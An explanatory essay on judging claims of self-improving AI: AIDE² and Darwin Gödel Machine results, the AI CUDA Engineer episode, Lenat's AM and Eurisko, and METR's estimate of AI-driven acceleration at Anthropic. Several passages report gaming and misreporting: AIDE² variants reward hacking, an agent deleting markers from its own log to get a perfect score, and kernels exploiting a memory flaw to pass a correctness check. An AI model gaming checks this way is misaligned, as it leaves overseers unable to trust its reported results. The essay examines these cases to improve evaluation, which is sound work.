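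| Test | Version 0 | Version 47 | Version 85 | Human-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| Reward hacking | 55% | 39% | 32% | 39% |

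Both later versions clearly beat version 0 on the first three benchmarks. Version 85 clearly beat the human-designed agent only on ALE-Bench, where that agent did no better than version 0. The differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are small enough to be due to chance.

WeatherBench 2 is the most interesting test because the search included nothing like it. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model. Versions 47 and 85 found nearly the same successful changes in all six of their runs, while version 0 and the human-designed agent each found a comparable solution in at most one of three runs. The later versions seem to search more reliably, though this is only one task.

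AIDE² had not selected for less reward hacking either. The percentages come from 38 combinations of a kernel and a model, so version 85 hacked in about 12 of them and the human-designed agent in about 15. The fall from about 21 in version 0 is more convincing than that difference of three. Another unrequested change was a repair to one task's scoring script, which had failed every test case whenever a single one crashed. The repair looks legitimate and doesn't affect the four outside benchmarks, but the change in scoring could account for part of the rise in the selection score.

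The agents became better at research, but they did not improve themselves. The human-designed agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 rewrites, while the agents under test ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The run is recursive only in that each accepted version supplied the code for the next rewrite. The accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of speeding up. There was little reason to expect a speedup, because the rewriter stayed the same throughout.

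The researchers tested recursion separately in what they call the ignition test. They put version 47 in charge of the rewriting and compared it with the human-designed agent in the same role. Each completed three runs of 50 steps, starting from version 47's code. The final selection scores averaged 0.780 with version 47 in charge and 0.782 with the human-designed agent. Version 47 got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-designed agent after about 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive.

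If that difference in speed is real, improvement took fewer steps but was no larger. Version 47 took 47 steps to produce. At a saving of 20 steps per run, the total saved would exceed 47 steps during the third run.

### The curve that would show compounding

A rising score is not enough to show that a system is getting better at improving itself, because the score can also rise when the part that makes the changes stays the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score nearly doubled while the original agent made every edit, and AIDE² made seven accepted improvements with a rewriter that never changed.

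The shape of the score curve is not a safe guide either. Suppose one improver removes 10% of the remaining failures in every round, while another starts at 10% and gets better by two percentage points each round. Both begin with an agent that solves 20% of its tasks:

| Round | Score with fixed improver | Score with improving improver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 2 | 35.2% | 36.6% |
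| 3 | 41.7% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 47.5% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 52.8% | 62.5% |

By round 5, the second improver is removing 18% of the remaining failures, nearly twice its original rate. But it gains only 8.2 points in that round, almost the same as its 8.0 points in round 1, because fewer failures remain. Anyone who saw only this curve would probably conclude that the improvements were not compounding. They could also make the opposite mistake if a group of tasks needs three tools, because the score may hardly move until the agent has the third and then jump, even though the improver is no better than before.

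To test whether the system gets better at improving itself, evaluators could freeze each version of the improver, starting with version 0, and give each the same starting agent, base model and budget. They would then plot the gain each version produces on held-out tasks against its version number. A flat line would mean that the system gets better at its tasks but not at improving itself, and a line that keeps rising would be evidence of compounding. If the benefit is efficiency, they could instead plot how much of the budget each version uses to reach a fixed score.

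*Hyperagents* and the AIDE study each give two points on such a curve. In *Hyperagents*, the second point is far above the first, but the first comes from a very poor improver. In the AIDE study, the two points are level, and the first comes from a strong improver. We would expect this if self-modification can bring a weak improver up to a reasonable standard and then stalls, but the systems and tasks differ too much to confirm it. A third point in either study, from a version that the improved improver had produced, would be more informative.

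If final scores vary between runs as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's did on Polyglot, three runs with each improver are enough to detect a ten-point difference. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 21 runs with each. If each run cost $22,000, as one SWE-bench search did, comparing just two improvers that closely would cost more than $900,000.

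## Reproducing a claimed improvement

Comparing two improvers closely might cost $900,000, but outsiders can check other parts of a claim for much less. At the prices Zhang and colleagues paid, running the Darwin Gödel Machine's original and final agents once each on the 200 SWE-bench tasks would cost about $2,400, and repeating the search would cost $22,000. Researchers use "reproduction" for both, and also for writing a new system from a published description.

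| Activity | What it requires | What success supports | Other reasons it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the saved versions | Their code, the tasks and the grader | The score rose | The base model or other software has changed |
| Repeating the search from the start | The original agent, the search code and the budget | The method usually produces gains of this size | An unlucky run |
| Rebuilding the system from its description | A complete description | The description includes whatever produced the result | A missing detail or a mistake by the rebuilders |

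Rerunning the saved versions on new tasks can show that true performance rose. Showing that the edits caused the rise also requires control runs. Only repeated searches with the old and new improvers, all starting from the same agent, can show that the system became better at improving itself.

A rerun also repeats any fault in the grader. Node 114, the agent that removed the markers from its own log, would get a perfect score on every rerun. A rerun can only confirm that the score was reported correctly, so an outsider who wants to learn more has to change something about the test.

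### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that searches for faster GPU kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. It uses language models to translate operations from PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, into kernels, and keeps the fastest versions. The system does not edit itself, but the evidence for it, as for many self-modifying systems, was an automatic score that rose during a search. Sakana AI reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations and published thousands of kernels with their timings.

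Within about a day, users of the social network X had run some of the kernels. Sakana AI had listed one, which multiplied two lower triangular matrices, as about 150 times as fast as PyTorch, but outsiders found that a working version was about three times slower than PyTorch.

Simple arithmetic could have shown that a 150-fold speed-up was suspect. Skipping the zeros cuts the number of multiplications to about a sixth, so the remaining arithmetic would have to run about 25 times as fast as in Nvidia's own carefully tuned library, which PyTorch uses.

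The checking program let a faulty kernel pass because it computed the correct answer with PyTorch before running the kernel and comparing the results. The kernel reserved memory for its answer but did not fill it properly. If that memory had just held PyTorch's answer, the correct numbers were already there and the comparison succeeded. The kernel failed the check when an outsider ran it before PyTorch.

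Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit that avoided the correctness check in a number of cases, and had exploited other weaknesses in the benchmark. The company apologised, tightened its checks and promised to revise its paper. In September 2025 its researchers published a new study with a benchmark designed to resist such exploits.

Running Sakana AI's own script again would have reproduced the false result. Outsiders found the fault by running the same kernel in a different way. They could do this quickly, without repeating the search, because the company had published the kernels. But they tested only a few kernels, so they did not establish how many of the other speed-ups were real.

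### What Lenat claimed for AM

The critics of AM, Lenat's program before Eurisko, had only a written description to work from. Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), reported that the program had rediscovered hundreds of mathematical concepts and theorems. It started with 115 simple concepts from set theory, such as equality and deletion, and about 250 heuristics, but no concept of numbers or proof. It arrived at whole numbers, multiplication and primes, and conjectured that every whole number has a unique factorisation into primes. Lenat's later paper, *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, put the time for these rediscoveries at one hour.

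Like Eurisko, AM stored each concept as a set of slots and worked through a list of tasks. Each concept had about 25 slots, most of them blank at the start, and filling one in sometimes produced a new concept.

The step from sets to numbers, on which AM's most important later discoveries depended, went roughly as follows, according to Haase:

1. AM had a LISP definition of when two lists are equal.
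2. It generalised this definition into a test that any two lists of the same length would pass.
3. An operation called CANONIZE looked for a way of rewriting lists so that lists of the same length became equal. It found that replacing every element with the symbol T would do this.
4. The rewritten lists contained nothing but Ts, so they differed only in length. Lenat named this new concept "Numbers".

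AM used CANONIZE only this once. Haase found that the operation could recognise only a few simple changes to lists and couldn't work on the concepts it produced. He also thinks the name mattered, because Lenat supplied the connection between a row of three Ts and the class of all three-element lists.

Lenat wrote that his program AM had discovered no mathematics new to mankind purely on its own, although it had inspired a little. He counted an idea as AM's own only if neither he nor the user already knew it, since his heuristics or the user's guidance might otherwise have unintentionally led the program to it. The main run described in the thesis was better than average, perhaps the best overall, and Lenat left out some of its duller tasks.

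He also ran experiments on the program. When he added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there as in its original subject. It kept working after many changes to its settings, but a few key concepts, such as equality, greatly affected what it found. These are useful controls, though readers had to take the results on trust.

### Ritchie and Hanna's objections

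In the best-known critique, which has the same short title as the thesis, Ritchie and Hanna (*AM*, 1984) argued that the program's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. They explain why this matters in their introduction, reprinted in *AM* (1990). When a researcher writes a large program and a theory of how it works, the working program makes the theory look credible. But if the program differs from the theory in detail, its success is not evidence for the theory, and nobody tests the theory in any other way.

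One objection concerned where AM kept its heuristics. According to the thesis, each concept has its own heuristics, and AM looks up the relevant ones for each task. Ritchie and Hanna could not see how this worked for heuristics that suggest new tasks. Lenat confirmed their guess. He had kept those heuristics in one long list and run them all whenever the rating of the best available task fell below a threshold. The objection was clearly justified, since someone who followed the thesis would have built a program that looked for new ideas at different times from AM.

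They also asked how a rule could depend on whether something else had already been tried, since a program that simply runs the relevant rules in order has no obvious way to check this. Lenat explained that AM went through the rules twice and kept a detailed record of its work on the current task. This answers the technical question, but it fits poorly with his insistence that the thesis had described the control structure correctly and that only the rules were more complicated than it suggested.

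The number of rules was also in dispute. The thesis lists 243 heuristics, but Lenat had written some of them together in larger blocks, so the program had about 150. He regarded this as a matter of presentation, but I think it matters more than that because the thesis credits AM's success to a large collection of separate rules. If three rules worked only as one block of code, nobody could remove one of them to see what it contributed.

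The most serious exchange concerned steps that the thesis left obscure, including some that Lenat had called hacks. A reader could reasonably suspect that he had written them to produce particular discoveries. Lenat agreed that these steps were central to AM, but said they contained knowledge about writing and testing tiny LISP programs, with nothing specific to mathematics or to the results he wanted. This may well be true, but a reader would have needed the code to check.

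Lenat also defended the thesis more generally, arguing that it could not have been too sloppy because Ritchie and Hanna had guessed the right answers to several of their questions. But they only knew their guesses were right because Lenat told them. He accepted their larger point about standards of reporting but wished they had chosen another program as their example.

### Lenat and Brown's reply

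Lenat and Brown's published reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributes much of the dispute to miscommunication and to heuristics that the thesis had omitted. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko*, an online guide to the papers, similarly blames the informal pseudocode in the thesis for misunderstandings among later critics. These explanations are a good defence against any suggestion that Lenat invented his results, but they do little to defend the thesis as a description, because the omitted heuristics would prevent someone else from rebuilding the program.

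The reply also gives a new explanation of AM's success, based on the close relationship between mathematics and LISP, the language in which AM stored its concepts. Here is how a LISP program might test whether two lists are equal:

1. If both lists are empty, answer yes. If only one is empty, answer no.
2. Check that the first elements are equal.
3. Remove the first elements and repeat the test on what remains.

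Deleting the second step leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. In a language that expressed equality differently, a small random change might have produced nothing useful.

Lenat found some support for this explanation in Eurisko, where changes to heuristics rarely produced useful rules until he split their code into small slots. The comparison is reasonable because the subject was the same before and after, but he changed much else about Eurisko in the same period.

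The new explanation also weakens the original claim. The thesis credited the heuristics with guiding AM through an immense space of possible concepts. If LISP made useful concepts common in that space, AM needed less guidance.

In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list, Dietterich (1987) counted three explanations from Lenat and his co-authors. Lenat's thesis credited the heuristics, Lenat and Brown credited the representation, and a 1987 paper by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum blamed the programs' limits on a lack of common-sense knowledge. Dietterich complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of them. He hypothesized that AM's operations for creating concepts produced so many interesting ones that even a brute-force search would have found them with a tolerable amount of computation.

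He had some evidence from Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, who had applied a set of such operations by brute force and obtained addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and several other ideas without altering the internal code of the starting concepts. This shows that a program can reach much of arithmetic without AM's heuristics, but the heuristics may still have mattered in AM, which also had to choose which of its many concepts to develop further.

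Haase stressed that second job. By his count, multiplication was one step from AM's starting concepts and the idea of divisors was only five steps away, so an exhaustive search would have found both. He was more impressed that AM defined numbers and primes and treated them as subjects for further study. He considered the LISP explanation correct but incomplete.

Haase also came closest to an independent rebuild. He wrote the first version of Cyrano almost directly from Lenat's descriptions of AM and Eurisko, and reported in 1986 that it could get from set theory to numbers and operations on them. This supports the general approach. But he then replaced important parts of the design, including CANONIZE, and the work was still unfinished in 1987, so Cyrano did not confirm AM's full list of discoveries. In *Learning from am*, Ritchie (1991) still described AM's behaviour as difficult to replicate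 or extend.

### The recovered source code

Lenat later said that he had kept no copy of AM or Eurisko. In November 2023, a programmer called White_Flame noticed while rereading Lenat's thesis that it named the files needed to run AM. A search for those names led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat's files there had been password-protected until his death earlier that year. They included the source code of both programs.

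In 2024, another programmer, seveno4, got Eurisko running "with almost no changes" in Medley, a modern revival of the Interlisp system that Lenat wrote it for. Anyone can now download a copy of Lenat's source, compile it in Medley and start the program with a single command. This shows that a substantial, working Eurisko existed. But running the program does not by itself reproduce the tournament fleets or the heuristics that Lenat reported, and nobody seems to have published a run that does.

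It is less clear whether AM's results can be reproduced. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame explains that the recovered files are of different ages. One of the main files is much newer than the others, and the program may need an older copy of it to run. Another file named in the thesis had at some point been split in two. Anyone rerunning AM would first have to work out which versions belong together, and even those might not be the ones that produced the results in the thesis.

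Reading the archive has so far been more informative than running the programs. The archive confirms that Ritchie and Hanna correctly worked out several details that the thesis had left unclear or got wrong. It also shows that they were not the first to complain. In January 1981, Bobrow, a colleague whom Lenat had thanked in the thesis, wrote to him about a draft paper on heuristics. In *Your Paper on Heuristics*, Bobrow (1981) said the draft "reads like an ARPA proposal rather than a report of technical results". (ARPA was the US defence agency that had funded AM.) He found so much advertising in the draft that he could not tell exactly what the results were.

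A working version of AM could settle some of the old arguments. Dietterich believed that AM rarely altered the LISP code of its concepts, while Lenat and Brown's explanation depends on such alterations. Counting them in a few runs would show who was right. Switching off the heuristics that choose between tasks would show how much AM depended on them for guidance.

Other evidence is probably permanently lost. The archive covers Lenat's years at Stanford, so it lacks any later versions he developed elsewhere. It also has no full record of how he guided the program. If a new run without his regular corrections failed to find a good fleet, that would not show the original reports were false, because Lenat never claimed the program had won without his help.

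### Repeating a search today

Zhang and colleagues published the Darwin Gödel Machine's code, so its results are much easier for outsiders to reproduce than AM's were for its critics. The obstacles now are cost, chance and the base models.

The SWE-bench search by Zhang and colleagues took about two weeks, even with two rounds running at a time. Three such searches, one after another, would take six weeks and cost about $66,000. Published results for self-modifying agents therefore tend to come from very few complete searches:

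| Experiment | Complete searches | Variation between them |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 1 | Unknown |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 3 | Average 40.7%, standard deviation 2.3 points |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Pro (run by Ren and colleagues) | 3 | 86.7% to 90.0% |
| AIDE² | 3 | Seven, two and four accepted rewrites |

With 50 tasks, each score in the three Polyglot searches must be a multiple of two percentage points, and only 38%, 42% and 42% fit the reported average and standard deviation. The main Polyglot run scored 38.0%. If it was one of the three, Zhang and colleagues based their detailed account on the lowest-scoring run rather than a lucky one.

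But three runs are too few to predict a fourth precisely. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the next run is about 29% to 52%. An outsider who repeated the search and got 32% would have no good reason to suspect an error. The SWE-bench result has no such range because it comes from one search.

A search can also depend on a single lucky discovery. If it finds an important tool in one run out of three, a single repeat will miss the tool two times out of three, and three repeats will all miss it about 30% of the time. Even several failed repeats may therefore mean only that the gain is unreliable. That is still useful to anyone paying for a search, who needs to know how often it works.

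The base model can also make a result hard to reproduce. The Darwin Gödel Machine used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write its edits, and Anthropic has since deprecated that model. Repeating the search with a newer model is a useful test of whether the method works more generally, but it doesn't reproduce the original experiment.

Models with public weights avoid this problem, since anyone can keep a copy, but some of them can't do the editing. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that two large open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B, could handle the self-improvement step in the Darwin Gödel Machine, while weaker ones such as gpt-oss-20b produced broken patches. The paper also reports that several open-weight models produced only empty or broken edits in Hyperagents. An empty edit leaves the agent unchanged, and a broken one produces an agent that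 cannot run, so the search has nothing to select in either case. A replication that fails this way indicates that the method needs a capable model, but it is hardly evidence against the gain that the original researchers measured with a stronger one.

Anyone who reports a failed replication should say how many edits produced a working agent. If none did, the search never really started. If half did and none of those agents scored higher, the failure is much more damaging to the original claim.

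### Records that make a check possible

Zhou and colleagues ask researchers who study self-evolving coding agents to do the following:

- Identify what persists, meaning exactly which parts of the agent a change altered and carried into later work.
- Compare the updated agent with a frozen copy of the earlier one, on held-out tasks and under matched conditions.
- Report regressions and costs as well as gains.

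To identify what persists, researchers need a saved copy of each version's code, memory and any changed weights. If an agent has saved 200 notes about past repairs, someone who downloads its code without the notes is testing a different agent.

The comparison with a frozen copy is possible only if the earlier version still runs. Zhou and colleagues point out that recording tool versions and other software dependencies lets others repeat many observations, although changes in the surrounding environment limit this. A list of the tasks researchers used to design edits and choose between candidates would let an outsider pick tasks the search had never used.

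Detecting regressions requires results for each task, because a total can hide them. If an agent goes from solving 50 of 100 tasks to solving 55, it may have gained five and lost none, or gained 15 and lost ten. In the second case, the new agent might be a poor replacement for the old one if the lost tasks were the ones its users cared about. Results for each task also let others do the paired tests described earlier without paying for new runs.

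Logs also matter because they show why the system made each edit and whether a successful attempt copied its answer. The record should include rejected candidates too, because the number of failed attempts affects how much of the best score is likely due to luck.

I would add a dated log of everything people did during the search, including restarts, changes to prompts and edits they removed by hand. Lenat intervened in Eurisko about a hundred times, so a log with one line per intervention would have been only a few pages long.

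## Claims that AI is speeding up its makers' research

When an AI company says that its models are speeding up its research, the system that improves itself is the whole company. Its staff use the current models to build the next one, but they also hire people, buy computers and decide what to try. Nobody can rerun the company from a saved copy, or compare it with an identical company that went through the same year without AI. This makes the causes of a gain much harder to separate than they are for an agent that edits its own harness.

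The evidence for these claims comes from three kinds of measure:

| Measure | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The share of code that AI writes | Whether the code was useful, and how much time it saved |
| Speed | How much faster staff do their own work | Delays elsewhere, such as waiting for an experiment to finish |
| Results | How quickly the models' capabilities rise | What caused the rise |

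### Code written by AI

In mid-2026 Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how staff wrote code themselves in 2021–2023, then used chatbots that supplied short snippets, and later used agents that write and edit entire files. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code* adds that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in earlier years. It also notes that nobody had audited the figures and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

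The share of a company's code that AI writes is weak evidence of progress. If engineers write as much as before and AI adds four useless lines for each of theirs, AI's share is 80% and the company has gained nothing. Even useful code may not save much time. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's week and AI makes it instantaneous, the same projects still take 60% as long, so the researcher is at most 1.67 times as fast.

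Researchers with faster tools may also do things they would once have skipped. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that eight times as much code implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output. The argument uses standard economic models and assumes that a line of code is as useful, and as concise, as it was before 2025. In a simple model of this type, output is proportional to

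(code)^0.4 × (other work)^0.6.

Under Kwa's assumptions, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times the output. If half the code is now padding, the figure falls to 1.7. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Anthropic also reported an internal test in which each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is a large gain in a relevant skill, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train models 52 times as fast, because engineers may already have tuned its code for real training runs.

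### How much faster staff think they are

A 2025 randomised trial by METR is the main reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

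The tools in that trial date from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is out of date. METR has since collected new data. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, summarises the data as a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thinks these figures are too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a trial that required them to do some of their work without it.

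Estimates from inside Anthropic are much higher. Responses to an internal survey in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, if taken literally, this figure means the company would be just as well off without AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. The essay considers this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up for research engineering at about 1.6 times at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

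METR (2026) criticized an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. By October, staff answering informal emoji polls on the company's Slack said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this result as very loose evidence.

### METR's estimate of the rate of progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure results. Chan and Huamani (2026) say in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to do the work and that METR accepts no payment, contrary to some commentators' description of the report as commissioned. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

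Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's review ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

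Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

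The assumptions matter this much because ability has no natural unit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* explains one common method, which it uses for an index of mathematical skill. The method gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

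where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose the best score on such an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 130 in the next. Progress has apparently doubled. But if the index spaces the harder questions twice as far apart as it should, the second year's gain is really ten points as well, and nothing has accelerated.

METR's estimate also depends on which models are included, and drops to 1.4 with models from every developer. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks.

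Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent unreleased internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. These models make a lasting change in pace more plausible, whereas from the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

Progress has accelerated by about this much before, apparently for a different reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. METR's baseline period starts a month earlier, so the new acceleration is in addition to that one. Still, the rate of progress nearly doubled around the time training methods changed, which is a good reason to examine the share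 that METR attributes to AI.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR's rough guess is that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of all progress. If the old rate was 1 and the new rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, or 40% of current progress. Without AI, Anthropic would still be making progress at 1.2 times the old rate.

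Uncertainty about the size of the acceleration matters at least as much as uncertainty about AI's share of it. With AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration, its contribution is 0.24 times the old rate of progress if progress is now 1.3 times as fast, and 1.6 times the old rate if progress is 3 times as fast.

METR reached the 80% by weighing the possible causes and making a subjective estimate, and readers can see only part of its reasoning. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, with AI becoming the main cause later. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. The 1.9 is an average for the whole period since October 2025, while the 80% applies only to the end of it, so multiplying them would probably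 overstate what AI contributed over the year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and through better methods. If each supplied half of the old growth and only the methods have sped up, they must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
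2. Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments grows as before, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

Cotra notes that this is close to the figure of 12 times from the Slack polls. The agreement is weak support, since the polls are unreliable and the estimate of 10 is very uncertain. The lower estimates from earlier in 2026 are harder to reconcile with a doubling of overall progress. By the same arithmetic, doubling researchers' labour would make methods improve only 1.4 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Either AI's help grew greatly within a few months, or something else contributed substantially to the doubling of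 overall progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, proposes that the missing factor is compute for experiments, as distinct from the training compute that METR ruled out. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computers to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

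(labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

If labour and compute both double, progress doubles too, but doubling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.46. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

The right share depends partly on the question. On Tadepalli's account, Anthropic would have bought the extra computers because AI made them more useful. Much of that compute would lose its value without AI assistance, so AI deserves some credit for what the compute achieved. The lower figure is more relevant to a government considering limits on compute for experiments, because it needs to know how much AI could do without that compute.

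### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the report, and METR could say when it did so. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Cotra, this included the reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic says it removed the details because they could help other developers speed up.

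When a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agrees with METR's conclusions but cannot give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Outsiders can examine the AECI estimate but have to trust METR on the rest. That is still better than having to trust Anthropic, since METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, although Anthropic could refuse requests for data.

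METR's access also revealed a difference between what Anthropic published and what it wrote privately. In August, the company's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

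The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. Plausible values range from 1.3 to 3, which is too wide a range to show whether Anthropic has met it.

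### Whether the acceleration will continue

Cotra's larger worry is that the effect compounds. Better models would speed up researchers further, and those researchers would then build better models sooner. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks.

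In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. He objects that recent gains come largely from training on problems with automatically checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, and that progress on those need not extend to everything self-improvement requires. He describes an experiment in which agents tackled research questions from unpublished papers by human researchers, who then graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but chose poor hypotheses, made little use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. Salvaggio also expects copies of one model to converge on the same ideas if nobody redirects them.

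None of this contradicts METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks and mainly describes AI helping people. Anthropic's staff still choose the hypotheses and can abandon a bad approach. The objection is stronger against the claim that the speedup will compound. If a tenth of research work is judgments that people must make at the old speed, labour can never become more than ten times as productive, however fast AI does the rest. Cotra estimates that the current increase is already about tenfold, so further acceleration may require models to take over some of those judgments. According to Brinsa, staff told METR of early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training.

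In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) doubts that even fully autonomous AI research would lead to runaway progress, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. In a simplified version of the argument, each doubling of capability makes the next one take twice as much research, so AI has to double the company's research output each time to keep up the pace. A loop a fifth as strong would raise output by only about 15% (2^(1/5) ≈ 1.15), and the company would have to make up the difference with more staff and computers.

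Naam published this in September, and part of his case was that he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report, six weeks later, is evidence that progress has sped up, but it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's other resources were growing too. Cotra accepts the same mechanism as Naam but disagrees with him about how strong the loop is. In her calculation, AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace.

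Another year of data could narrow that disagreement. If progress stayed at about twice the old rate, Naam could reasonably attribute the sustained pace to growing budgets. If progress reached three or four times the old rate while staff and compute grew no faster than before, his estimate would be hard to defend.
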